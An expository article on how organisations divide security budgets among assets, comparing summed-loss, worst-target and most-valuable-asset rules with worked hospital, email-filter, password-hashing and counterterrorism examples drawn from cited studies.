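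The size of the largest losses also changes over time. According to Cyentia, the 90th-percentile loss from system intrusions fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, while for ransomware it rose from $5.0 million to $27.6 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the average ransomware event in one set of insurance claims lasted 25 days and cost $5.3 million, and that the largest single loss exceeded $500 million, about 94 times the average. In Verizon's claims, lost business during an outage had the highest median of any type of loss. A firm that assumes its most valuable asset is its data may therefore be protecting the wrong thing, since much of the damage now comes from interrupted work.

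### How organisations rank their assets

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has used a method called Crown Jewels Analysis since the late 2000s. It ranks assets by what would stop if they failed. MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* (2023) defines a crown jewel as a device, whatever its price, whose failure can cause one or more of an organisation's mission objectives to fail.

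The analysts start from the objectives, divide them into tasks and functions, and ask the staff which systems each one needs. The resulting map shows what each objective depends on and which objectives would be affected if a system failed. In a hospital, treating patients requires their records, the records require a database, and the database may require a login server that holds no medical data. The login server could then rank as high as the database. In a version of the analysis for healthcare, MITRE (2021) explains that organisations already know many of their crown jewels, and that the analysis confirms these and reveals others they didn't expect. The results help them plan safeguards and procedures for continuing to work during an attack.

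The map can miss what an intruder wants, because it records what the hospital's work needs. Change Healthcare's remote-access portal, for example, mattered mainly as a way in. Practitioners have noticed the problem, and MITRE has republished a trade-press account in which industrial crown jewels now include remote access gateways and cloud platforms. The auditor Baranya also warns in *The main goal is to identify mission-critical cyber assets* that the analysis is not enough without further steps, such as a threat assessment.

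Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, has a method for protecting power grids and other critical infrastructure called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. It ranks events instead of assets. Engineers list the disruptions a cyberattack could cause and score each on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the outage and the danger to the public. They keep the few worst events, trace the equipment and suppliers involved, and work out how a skilled attacker would cause each one. Then they look for a way to make the event impossible, preferably with a physical device. For example, a mechanical valve that stops a turbine from spinning too fast works whatever an intruder has done to the software. The engineers assume that a determined attacker will get in, so they don't consider likelihood when choosing the events.

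US civilian agencies keep lists of high value assets. Under a 2018 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, an asset can qualify because its information is valuable to the government or its adversaries, because the agency can't carry out its essential work without it, or because it helps protect the civilian government's systems as a whole. A Department of Homeland Security directive that year required agencies to submit their lists, let government teams test selected assets, and fix serious weaknesses within 30 days or send a plan to fix them.

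The fourth programme applies to government contractors. NIST released the current version of its Special Publication 800-172, revision 3, on 13 May 2026. It sets extra requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Agencies, rather than NIST, decide which information belongs to a critical programme or a high value asset, and can then write the requirements into the contract of any firm that holds it. Revision 3 expands the requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset tracking and suppliers. Two days after the release, the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) advised contractors to plan for the new requirements before the Department of War adopts them into its certification scheme.

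In *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, Pillitteri and Ross describe the enhanced requirements as a supplement to an earlier set, Special Publication 800-171. A contractor therefore protects all such information to a common standard and adds further protection for the most important part. This is milder than a strict rule of protecting the most valuable asset first.

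### Where a ranking by value goes wrong

The pure rule treats an asset's value as its exposure. In the hospital example, it puts the ICT group ahead of the clinical group, even though the clinical group's expected loss is larger. A hospital that followed the rule strictly could spend its whole budget on ICT.

The most valuable asset is often already the best protected, so further protection does little. Take an engineering company whose design archive is worth $10 million and has a 1% chance of a breach each year. For $200,000 the company can halve that chance, which saves $50,000 a year. For the same money it could give all its staff a second login step and reduce its yearly losses from stolen passwords by $400,000. The archive would have to be worth more than $80 million to be the better purchase. An owner who fears ruin might still choose the archive at a lower value, but under the rule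 of protecting the most valuable asset first, the owner would choose it whether that meant giving up $400 or $400,000 in savings elsewhere.

The ranking also depends on how the planner groups assets in the list. A customer database worth $10 million ranks above a payroll system worth $3 million. If the planner lists the database as five regional ones worth $2 million each, payroll comes first, although the customer data still sit on the same server. The sum of expected losses would be the same under either list. A spreadsheet of asset values won't show that all five regions rely on one server, but analysts can avoid this mistake by using a dependency map.

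Even a firm that cares only about extreme losses may do better with broad protection. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 of the costliest incidents from 2015 to 2019 and found that most extreme losses came from familiar weaknesses and well-resourced attackers. In 22 of the incidents, attackers exploited known flaws that the victims could have patched, and those incidents cost about $8 billion. The 2025 study found that compromised accounts were the most common way in throughout 2016 to 2024, appearing in 43% to 60% of incidents. Patches and stronger logins protect the most valuable assets too, because intruders often reach them through ordinary machines. This evidence suggests that ranking assets by value is a poor way to choose what security to buy, though it doesn't refute protecting the most valuable asset first at a plant where a single event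 could kill people.

### A model of misjudged probabilities

People may also favour valuable assets for a bad reason. In experiments on choices between gambles, people typically treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Economists often describe this with a formula by Drazen Prelec, in which a person perceives a true probability $p$ as

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}$$

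If $\alpha$ is 1, the person sees probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a 1% chance feels like 12% and a 90% chance like 72%.

Abdallah, Cason and colleagues, in *The Effect of Behavioral Probability Weighting in a Simultaneous Multi-Target Attacker-Defender Game*, built this distortion into a security game. The defender has four assets, worth 1000, 200, 40 and 8 to both sides. Each side has 10 units of effort to divide among them and moves without seeing the other's choice. If the defender puts $x$ units on an asset and the attacker puts $y$ on it, the attack succeeds with probability

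$$p(x,y) = e^{-x-1}\,(1 - e^{-y})$$

The 1 in the exponent stands for protection that every asset already has. The defender minimises the sum of the perceived losses.

An unbiased defender already favours the valuable assets. Under the equilibrium conditions that Abdallah and colleagues derive, the defender puts about 4.9 units on the most valuable asset, 3.3 on the second, 1.7 on the third and 0.1 on the least valuable, while the attacker puts 2.5 on each. A little more defence would then reduce the true expected loss by about 2.5 per unit on any asset. To a defender with $\alpha = 0.5$, however, more defence appears to reduce the loss by 17.6 per unit on the most valuable asset and only 1.3 on the least valuable. The most valuable asset's true chance of a breach is just 0.25%, but the distortion makes it look like almost 9%. The defender therefore moves effort to the asset that is already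 best protected, and the attacker turns to the others.

In the simulations, the defender's true expected loss rose from 26.96 without bias to 100.12 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Both figures seem to leave out the existing protection. With that protection included, the published formula gives about 9.9 for the unbiased defender, and the same correction would reduce the other figure to about 37, so the loss still nearly quadruples. However, $\alpha = 0.2$ is an extreme distortion, under which the defender perceives a 1% chance as 26%.

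The model also counts any departure from the smallest total as an error. A defender who puts extra effort into the most valuable asset because losing it would close the firm would therefore look the same as a biased one. A manager can tell the two apart by asking whether the extra spending would still seem right if the breach probability were stated as a frequency, such as once in 400 years.

### What people do in the laboratory

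The simulations involve no human subjects, but members of the same research group have run experiments on how people divide a security budget. In *Network defense and behavioral biases*, Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) recruited 91 students at Purdue University and analysed the decisions of 87. Each student had 24 units of defence to place on the steps of a computer network to keep an attacker from reaching one critical machine. The attacker was a program that saw their defences and took the weakest route. Students played ten rounds on each of five networks and earned money if they stopped the attacker.

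In three of the networks, two routes lead to the critical machine. Each has two steps of its own, and both then pass through the same final step, so a unit placed there protects against both routes instead of one. In the first of these networks, a student who puts all 24 units on the shared step stops 73% of attacks, compared with about 55% for one who spreads them evenly over the five steps.

*MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 145 students, who also had 24 units and ten rounds on each of two networks. One network had a shared step. The other had a step connecting two routes, and the best plan spends nothing on that step, however distorted the student's view of probabilities. Woods and colleagues also included a network of this kind. The table gives the share of students who followed the best plan in each case.

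| Experiment | Best plan | Students who followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woods and colleagues, shared step | All units on the shared step | 26.4% |
| Woods and colleagues, shared step, weaker units | All units on the shared step | 16.1% |
| *MORSHED*, shared step | All units on the shared step | 27% |
| Woods and colleagues, connecting step | None on the connecting step | About a third |
| *MORSHED*, connecting step | None on the connecting step | 29% |

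Most students spread their units too thinly. Distorted perception of probabilities can explain part of this, because it makes a small investment on a neglected step seem more effective than it is. To measure the distortion separately, Woods and colleagues had the students choose between attack routes with known chances of success. A fifth of them had an $\alpha$ of at least 0.95, which means their perception was nearly accurate, and a fifth were below 0.64. Students with less distortion put more on the shared step, but the correlations were weak, at 0.26 and 0.23 in the two networks where putting all the units there was optimal. The measure also predicted who would waste units on the connecting step, where distortion should make no difference. Woods and colleagues suspect that the measure partly captures reasoning ability.

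In each of the networks with a shared step, about 40% of the students put less on it than even a severe distortion would justify. Woods and colleagues also found that some students divide a budget evenly among whatever options they see, and that some prefer to stop an attacker early or late along the route even though the result is the same. Experience helped a little in the *MORSHED* experiment, where the average amount on the shared step rose by about one unit over the ten rounds.

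Security professionals might do better than students. Abdallah and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies that compared students with professionals in other fields. Nine of the studies found no difference, and only one found that the professionals came closer to the theory. None of them involved dividing a security budget.

Both experiments had only one critical machine in each network, so they tested where people spend along the path to an asset, not how they choose between assets of different value. The students spread their defences too widely, while the simulated defenders concentrated theirs too much. A manager with several assets might make either mistake, perhaps by giving every system a similar share or by spending too much on the one whose loss is easiest to imagine. Abdallah, Cason and colleagues propose testing their prediction on human subjects.

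## When the objectives lead to different budgets

The correct budget depends on the objective, so we can judge whether a defender spreads a budget too thinly or concentrates it too much only after choosing an objective. In the hospital example, a planner can work out the correct budget under each objective by knowing how quickly each of the three user groups' losses falls as spending on that group rises.

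### Two rules for dividing the same money

Suppose that spending $x_i$ on group $i$ leaves a loss of

$$r_i = L_i\, e^{-k_i x_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss from an attack on group $i$ when it is unprotected, and $k_i$ measures how effectively spending reduces that loss. Each extra unit of money removes the same proportion of the remaining loss, which is 39% when $k_i = 0.5$, 63% when $k_i = 1$, and 86% when $k_i = 2$.

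Under the summed-loss objective, a small extra amount spent on group $i$ lowers the total at a rate of $k_i r_i$. By Gordon and Loeb's marginal condition, the total is as small as the budget allows when

$$k_i r_i = \mu \quad \text{for every group that gets money}$$

and every other group has $k_i L_i \le \mu$. The condition leaves each funded group with a loss of $\mu / k_i$, so a group that responds half as well to money ends up with twice the loss.

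Under the worst-target objective, only the largest loss matters. The hospital spends on the worst group until its loss has fallen to that of the next worst, then spends on both, and so on. When the money runs out,

$$r_i = t \quad \text{for every group that gets money}$$

and the groups with no money have losses of $t$ or less.

If $k$ is the same for all groups, the two rules give the same budget, because equalizing $k r_i$ also equalizes $r_i$. With losses of 20, 25 and 20, $k = 1$ everywhere and 2 units to spend on training, either planner would put about 0.59, 0.82 and 0.59 into the groups and leave a loss of 11.1 in each.

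The match depends on the exponential curve, though. Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach functions has this shape, with $k = \alpha \ln(1/v)$, where $v$ is the vulnerability. So two information sets with vulnerabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 have different values of $k$, and a planner who funds both to minimise the total leaves about 3.1 times as much loss at the more vulnerable set.

The two objectives can lead to different budgets even when the targets respond to money in the same way. Suppose two targets have losses of 100 and 25, each loss $L$ falls to $L/(1+x)$ after spending $x$, and the budget is 4. Spending 3 on the larger target and 1 on the smaller minimizes the total loss and leaves losses of 25 and 12.5. Spending 3.8 and 0.2 minimizes the worst loss and leaves about 20.8 at each target. Each additional dollar spent on the larger target removes a smaller proportion of its loss, so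 minimizing the total loss puts less money there.

### Three plans for the hospital

For the hospital, $L$ is 20 for ICT staff, 25 for clinical staff and 20 for administrative staff. In the original table, these were expected losses that already included a forecast of who would be attacked. To leave the choice of target to the attacker, we treat the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in that table as the chance that an attack on each group succeeds. An attack on the ICT group then causes an average loss of 20, because it has a 0.2 chance of reaching assets worth 100.

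Let $k$ be 2 for ICT, 1 for clinical and 0.5 for administration, and let the budget be 2. (The values of $k$ are invented. ICT staff do respond best to training in Panda and colleagues' figures, but by a much smaller margin.) The summed-loss plan has to satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{40}{\mu} + \ln\frac{25}{\mu} + 2\ln\frac{10}{\mu} = 2$$

which gives $\mu \approx 8.94$. The worst-target plan has to satisfy

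$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{20}{t} + \ln\frac{25}{t} + 2\ln\frac{20}{t} = 2$$

which gives $t \approx 12.0$. Under the most-valuable-asset rule, the hospital spends everything on ICT.

| Plan | Spending on ICT, clinical, administration | Loss left in ICT | Clinical | Administration | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed loss | 0.75, 1.03, 0.22 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| Worst target | 0.25, 0.73, 1.02 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 36.1 |
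| Most valuable asset | 2, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 25 | 20 | 45.4 |

The planner who minimizes summed loss gives the administrative staff a ninth of the budget because they are a poor investment, and would give them nothing if the budget were below about 1.6. The planner who protects the worst target has to give them half, because they respond so poorly to spending that they need more of it.

The summed-loss planner puts its first 0.22 units entirely into ICT, where each unit reduces loss the most, while the worst-target planner puts its first 0.22 units entirely into the clinical group, which has the largest loss.

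The ICT-only plan has the highest total and the highest maximum, but it protects the ICT group best. An attack on that group succeeds 0.4% of the time, compared with 4.5% under the summed-loss plan and 12% under the worst-target plan. A hospital that couldn't survive the loss of its ICT assets might choose the ICT-only plan despite the extra damage elsewhere.

If the groups form a weakest-link system, only the chance of a breach matters. Suppose attackers try all three groups and the attempts are independent. The plan with the smallest chance of any breach spends 0.12 on ICT, 0.61 on clinical staff and 1.26 on administration. Its chance of a breach is 64.6%, compared with 65.4% for the worst-target plan and 77.7% for the summed-loss plan. The worst-target plan comes close partly by luck. It spends heavily on administration because that group's loss is hard to reduce, and administration also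 happens to be the easiest group to breach.

### An attacker who can afford several targets

An attacker who sees the defences and can hit $m$ of the groups will choose the $m$ with the largest remaining losses, and the hospital's loss is the sum of those. This assumes that damage adds up across targets. Korzhyk and colleagues make the same assumption when they extend their security games to an attacker with several resources, and in their model a second attack on the same target adds no damage.

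| Plan | Attacker hits one group | Two groups | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst target | 12.0 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| Best plan against two attacks | 13.6 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| Summed loss | 17.9 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| Most valuable asset | 25.0 | 45.0 | 45.4 |

The worst-target plan is best against one attack, and the summed-loss plan is best against three. Against two attacks, the worst-target plan's loss is 2.7 lower than the summed-loss plan's, and a plan designed for two attacks lowers it by only another 0.2. That plan leaves losses of 10.2 in ICT, 10.2 in the clinical group and 13.6 in administration. The attacker is sure to hit administration, where spending reduces losses slowly, and the hospital keeps losses equal in the other two groups so that neither is a better second target.

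The worst-target plan can lose its lead before an attacker reaches every target, but in this example it keeps its lead when the attacker reaches two out of three. How early the switch comes depends on how much the groups differ in $k$, and the hospital with equal values of $k$ has no switch.

Ogryczak and Tamir (2003), in *Minimizing the sum of the k largest functions in linear time*, studied the same objective for a different purpose, which was deciding where to put a facility so that the customers who live farthest away have the least distance to travel in total. Counting only the single farthest customer gives one classical location problem, and counting all customers gives another. Their formula for the sum of the $m$ largest losses is

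$$\Theta_m = \min_{t} \Big[\, m\,t + \sum_i \max(r_i - t,\, 0) \Big]$$

The best $t$ is the $m$-th largest loss. For the summed-loss plan and two attacks, $t$ is 8.9, and the formula gives 2 × 8.9 plus the 9.0 by which administration's loss exceeds $t$, or 26.8. With this formula, the planner does not have to check every set of $m$ targets. If the remaining losses fall linearly with spending, standard linear programming software can find the best plan.

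A hospital that doesn't know $m$ can weight the possibilities. If $M$ is the number of groups hit and $r_{(1)}, r_{(2)}, \dots$ are the losses from largest to smallest, the expected loss is

$$\sum_j P(M \ge j)\; r_{(j)}$$

because the $j$-th largest loss occurs only if the attacker hits at least $j$ groups. Ogryczak and Tamir's method also covers sums of this kind, with weights that never rise along the list. Suppose the chances of one, two and three attacks are 50%, 30% and 20%. The weights are then 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The worst-target plan costs 20.5 on average, the plan for two attacks 20.8 and the summed-loss plan 23.3. If attackers hit either one group or all three, the worst-target plan is better than the summed-loss plan as long as a single attack is more than 45% likely.

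### The link with conditional value at risk

Investors use nearly the same formula. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, start from value at risk, the amount that a portfolio's loss will stay within with some chosen probability, such as 95%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the losses beyond that amount. For $q$ equally likely scenarios with losses $f_1, \dots, f_q$ and a chosen probability $\beta$, they estimate CVaR by minimising

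$$t + \frac{1}{q(1-\beta)} \sum_{j} \max(f_j - t,\, 0)$$

over $t$. Put the targets in place of the scenarios and let $q(1-\beta) = m$, and this becomes Ogryczak and Tamir's formula divided by $m$. The average of the $m$ largest of $n$ losses is therefore the CVaR of the worst $m/n$ of cases, a connection that *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (2021) states directly. For a firm with 100 targets, defending against an attacker who can hit five of them is the same calculation as minimising 95% CVaR. At $m = 1$ the calculation reduces to the worst target and at $m = n$ to the plain average.

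Rockafellar and Uryasev prefer CVaR to value at risk because value at risk is awkward to minimise and can make two combined portfolios look riskier than the sum of their separate risks. For a security planner, the more concrete problem is that value at risk counts only the $m$-th largest loss, so minimising it could leave the $m-1$ worst targets undefended. With two attacks, the hospital would spend nothing on administration and reduce the loss from each of the other two groups to 6.1. The second-largest loss would then be only 6.1, but attacks on administration and one other group would cause a total loss of 26.1.

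This figure is different from the CVaR of the firm's yearly losses, which an insurer might ask for. It averages over targets and doesn't assign probabilities to years. A clinic with a small chance of losing its records and closing would need the yearly CVaR.

The link also gives $m$ a second interpretation, because the sum of the $m$ largest losses is the highest expected loss possible when the attack probabilities add up to $m$ and none is above 1. A planner who uses this sum trusts an estimate of how many attacks will come but not of which targets they will hit. The summed-loss planner needs to trust both estimates, unless the attackers hit everything.

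### Why the objective made no difference in the hospital study

The efficacies Panda and colleagues published are enough to check what changed when they switched their objective from the worst target to the sum. Each of the two safeguards has four settings, including "do nothing", so there are sixteen combinations. For each combination, the table gives the total remaining loss and then the largest loss in any one group, with the efficacies multiplied as in their model.

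| Awareness training | No recognition training | Tests | Games | Videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65 / 25 | 51 / 20 | 30.5 / 12.5 | 24 / 10 |
| Once a year | 44.5 / 17.5 | 34.95 / 14 | 20.95 / 8.75 | 16.5 / 7 |
| Twice a year | 30.5 / 12.5 | 24 / 10 | 14.45 / 6.25 | 11.4 / 5 |
| Monthly | 17.5 / 7.5 | 13.8 / 6 | 8.35 / 3.75 | 6.6 / 3 |

The two objectives rank all sixteen plans in the same order, with the same two pairs tied. A hospital choosing among these plans would therefore find the same ones best under either objective, whatever the budget and the cost of the safeguards.

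The objectives agree because of how the study is designed. Every safeguard covers all three groups, and a plan that leaves less loss in one group never leaves more in another, so the hospital never has to choose between groups. The clinical and administrative groups have identical efficacies. Any objective that falls when each group's loss falls, including the chance of at least one breach and the loss in the most valuable group, must then rank the plans the same way. The case study therefore can't show that one objective is better than another.

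That changes if the hospital can train each group at its own level. If it uses only awareness training and has 41 units of working time, it has just enough to train everyone once a year. Under the worst-target objective it does so, leaving losses of 13, 17.5 and 14. Under the summed-loss objective it trains ICT staff monthly, administrative staff twice a year and clinical staff never. The losses are then 4, 25 and 10, and the training takes only 32 units.

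| Plan | One group attacked | Two groups | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train everyone once a year | 17.5 | 31.5 | 44.5 |
| Skip the clinical staff | 25 | 35 | 39 |

Here the disagreement comes from Panda and colleagues' own figures, not from invented values of $k$. The summed-loss planner leaves out the clinical staff because training so many people takes too much time.

### Email filters set person by person

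A defender who can set protection separately for each target must decide whom to protect less, a question that couldn't arise in the hospital model. Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015) answered it for email in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*. Spear phishing is fraudulent email written for a particular person. An organisation's filter scores each message and blocks those above a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more malicious messages but also blocks more legitimate ones, and the organisation can set a different threshold for each employee.

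The attacker in their model can write to at most $A$ users, since many copies of the same malicious message would raise an alarm. If the filter lets through a share $f_u$ of the malicious messages to user $u$, and $L_u$ is the expected damage from delivering them, the organisation's loss is

$$\sum_{u \text{ targeted}} f_u L_u \;+\; \sum_{u} \big( f_u N_u + FP(f_u)\, C_u \big)$$

$N_u$ is the damage from ordinary malicious mail, such as mass phishing, $FP(f_u)$ is the share of legitimate mail the filter blocks, and $C_u$ is the cost of blocking it. The attacker picks the $A$ users with the highest $f_u L_u$, so the first sum is the $m$-largest objective with $m = A$. The remaining terms are summed over all users because mass mailings reach everyone. When $A = 1$, the attacker targets only the user with the highest $f_u L_u$. When $A$ equals the number of employees, the whole expression is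 a summed loss.

Laszka and colleagues proved that the best plan combines the two rules. It gives some users the same $f_u L_u$, as the worst-target rule would, and sets the filter for each of the others individually. A hypothetical office of three people, one of whom the attacker emails, illustrates why. Ordinary malicious mail costs 1 per person if the filter lets it all through, and losing all legitimate mail costs 6. A filter that lets through a share $f$ of malicious mail blocks a share $(1-f)^2$ of legitimate mail.

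| Employee | Damage if all targeted mail gets through | Malicious mail let through | Loss if targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | 10 | 43% | 4.3 |
| Clerk | 6 | 71% | 4.3 |
| Intern | 2 | 92% | 1.8 |

If the office assumed that the attacker would choose the manager, it would let through only 8% of the manager's malicious mail but 92% of the others'. The attacker would write to the clerk instead and cause a loss of 5.5. The office would also have blocked most of the manager's legitimate mail for nothing, and its total cost would be 12.5 instead of 8.8. Tightening the manager's filter helps only until the clerk becomes the better target, so the office makes the two equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker would not write to the intern under either plan, so the office sets the intern's filter based only on ordinary mail.

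To test the method, Laszka and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two public email collections, one of them from the energy company Enron, and invented 31 users. A few users could cause much more damage than the rest, as in a typical hierarchy. They compared their personalised thresholds with two uniform ones. One was set on the assumption that the attacker picks users at random, and the other on the assumption that the attacker targets the users with the highest $L_u$, as a defender who protects the most valuable asset first would expect. The personalised thresholds produced lower losses for every value of $A$ they tried, and the advantage didn't shrink as $A$ grew.

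The comparison leaves out an obvious rival, a filter that personalises thresholds according to a fixed forecast. Both alternatives it includes give every user the same threshold, so part of the gain may come from treating users differently rather than from reasoning about the attacker. The missing filter would have separated these two effects. The simulated attacker also always responds exactly as the personalised thresholds assume.

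### When losses don't add up

Zhao, An and Kiekintveld (2016), in *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, objected to adding up losses across users. If ten employees can all open the same database, an attacker who has deceived one of them gains nothing more by deceiving a second. The attacker in their model writes to one user at a time, observes the result, pays for each attempt and stops after obtaining the credential.

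If the filter blocks a message, the attacker can send another. So a filter that merely lowers the chance of delivery doesn't protect anyone against a patient attacker. It helps only when it makes an attempt cost more than it is worth. The attacker will include user $u$ in the plan if

$$f_u\, a_u\, b_u\, V > c_u$$

where $a_u$ is the chance that a delivered message deceives the user, $b_u$ the chance that the user has access, $V$ the value of the credential and $c_u$ the cost of an attempt. Suppose $V$ is 1,000, an attempt costs 2, and the product of $a_u$ and $b_u$ is 0.1. A filter that lets through 3% of malicious messages leaves the user exposed, and one that lets through 2% takes the user off the list.

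If ten such users remain on the list, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting the credential. Deterring the attacker from targeting five of them cuts that to 41%. Adding up the ten users' expected losses would give 1,000, as if the theft were certain. This is a weakest-link system because the attacker can get the credential through any one user, but the defender can remove links by making them unprofitable to attack. For each user, the defender either filters strictly enough to deter the attacker or sets the filter for ordinary mail and accepts the exposure.

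Neither the equal-marginal rule nor the equal-loss rule fits that kind of decision, because both assume each extra unit of protection does at least some good.

### Passwords that may not be worth protecting

In *DAHash*, Bai and Blocki (2021) found a similar threshold in password storage. A well-run website stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. A thief who steals the file has to guess passwords, hash each guess and compare the results with the stolen hashes. The site can make each hash take more computation, which increases the thief's work per guess but also the site's work per login. Computing capacity is therefore a security budget, which sites usually spread evenly over all users.

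A thief keeps guessing only while the next guess should earn more than it costs. In one set of Yahoo data, about 1% of users had chosen the most popular password. If a stolen password sells for $4, the low end of a price range that Bai and Blocki cite, trying the most popular password on a random account earns 4 cents on average. The site would have to make every guess cost more than 4 cents to deter the thief. Trying a password that one user in a million has chosen earns 0.0004 cents on average, so a far cheaper hash would deter that guess. Bai and Blocki conclude that the effort a site spends on its weakest passwords is "(almost certainly) wasted".

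The system groups passwords by strength and gives each group its own hashing cost, while keeping the average cost per login the same. It aims to minimise the share of passwords that a profit-seeking thief cracks, which is a summed loss with every password counted equally. Each group's hashing cost must be at least one tenth of the average, so that no user goes without protection.

The best allocation depends on what a password is worth to the thief. On the RockYou collection of 32.6 million passwords, with three groups, Bai and Blocki found this pattern as the value rises relative to the site's average cost per login:

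| Value of a password, as a multiple of the cost per login | Where the site spends most |
| --- | --- |
| 4,000 to 100,000 | Weak passwords, at about three times the average cost |
| 1 million to 10 million | Shifts from weak to medium passwords |
| Above 10 million | Strong passwords |
| Too high to protect any group | Equal spending on all |

While the site can still save the weak passwords, it concentrates on them, much as a worst-target planner would. Once it can't, it gives them only the minimum protection and shifts its effort to the next-weakest group. A worst-target planner would keep concentrating on the weak passwords because they are still the most likely to be cracked.

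In the simulations, DAHash reduced the share of cracked passwords by up to 15% on recorded password collections and up to 20% on distributions that Bai and Blocki estimated with password-guessing tools. Using three groups gave most of the benefit, and using five added little. The runs on recorded collections generously assumed that the site knew the exact distribution of its users' passwords. The runs with estimated distributions were a harder test, because the site tuned its hashing effort on one sample and faced the thief on another. The allocation changed little when the thief's valuation shifted slightly, so the site needs only a rough estimate of that valuation.

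In the results, users gained nothing by choosing a worse password, because thieves cracked no medium or strong passwords until they had cracked all the weak ones. This held even though the site gives good passwords the hashes that take the least computation for a while.

DAHash suits a shop whose customers each have a separate account. A company whose employees' passwords all open the same network would benefit much less, because a thief who has cracked the weak third of the passwords already has access to the network.

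## Whether attackers adapt to the defences

Planners who add up expected losses usually keep the attack probabilities fixed while choosing what to buy. But an adaptive attacker sees or infers the defences and attacks whatever they leave weak, so each purchase changes the probabilities used to justify it. In Bai and Blocki's model, for example, a password thief looks at what the website has done before deciding which guesses are worth making.

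### Probabilities that depend on the defence

In US counterterrorism, the product of attack probability, chance of success and value at stake is called "threat × vulnerability × consequence". Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that ranking targets by this product can send money to the wrong places. His examples came from a framework that the Department of Homeland Security used to protect infrastructure.

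The factors may depend on each other, a criticism that Brown and Cox (2011) repeat in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose guards leave a gate open on half of all days, and an attacker who watches the gate strikes on exactly those days. The chance of an attack on a given day is 50%, and so is the chance that the gate is open. The formula multiplies the two and gives a 25% chance of a successful attack. The true chance is 50%, because the attacker never comes when the gate is shut.

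Brown and Cox mainly object that the probabilities describe what the defender knows, while the attack depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has read the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, however good the experts are. Another attacker, unsure of what would work, might try whatever the defender lists as most likely to succeed. A list in random order would then predict the attack as well as the experts' list.

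Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's longer example, an attacker can carry out plan A or plan B, perhaps against two port cities. Both sides initially believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut that toll to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both. The attacker cares only about success and so should prefer B. A defender using a conventional analysis would therefore give B an attack probability of 1 and spend the whole budget there. But the attacker may do some research first, and will switch to A if they learn that B would fail.

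| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox work out the case in the middle row, and the other rows follow from the attack probabilities they give. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should split the budget, because its worst outcome is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend this method, robust optimisation, in which the defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts and picks the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

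They also suggest that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since an attacker who learns that neither would work won't attack. The number of attacks is lowest in that case, but the number of deaths isn't. With no defences, the expected death toll is 720,000 if the attacker can research both plans and 600,000 if the attacker can research neither.

A planner can accept all this and still add up expected losses. Let $h_i(x)$ be the probability that the attacker picks target $i$ after seeing plan $x$, and $D_i(x)$ the expected loss from an attack there. The total is

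$$\sum_i h_i(x)\, D_i(x)$$

An attacker who strikes once and wants to do the most damage puts all the probability on the target with the largest $D_i(x)$, so the sum of expected losses equals that loss. The worst-target objective is therefore the sum of expected losses when the attacker chooses the probabilities. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox and colleagues favoured two-level models of this kind, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each plan before picking one.

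The defender still has to know what the attacker wants. If the defender protects only port B, an attacker who wants the most deaths would switch to A, where the expected toll is 300,000, compared with 60,000 at B. Brown and Cox's attacker, who cares only about success, would still choose B.

### One probability counted twice

The hospital model counts the chance of an attack twice. Panda and colleagues multiply each loss by the attack probability $R_i$, and their attacker also picks group $i$ with a probability $\alpha_i$ that comes out of the game. If the hospital trains at level $j$, its expected loss is

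$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, R_i A_i\,\big(1 - E(j,i)\big)$$

An attacker who has already decided to target the ICT staff goes ahead, in effect, only one time in five.

Without $R_i$, the stakes are 100 for ICT, 50 for clinical staff and 25 for administrative staff, instead of 20, 25 and 20. ICT then has both the most valuable assets and the highest stakes, which makes it the worst target. A hospital with no training would therefore start with ICT under either the worst-target objective or the most-valuable-asset rule.

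The correction also changes the advice about training. With $R_i$ in the formula, training nobody was better than any of the courses. The table shows the hospital's costs in the awareness game recalculated without $R_i$, again giving lost working time the same weight as losses from attacks.

| Awareness training | Attack on ICT | Attack on clinical | Attack on administrative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
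| None | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Once a year | 66 | 65 | 27.5 |
| Twice a year | 42 | 85 | 32.5 |
| Monthly | 32 | 375 | 127.5 |
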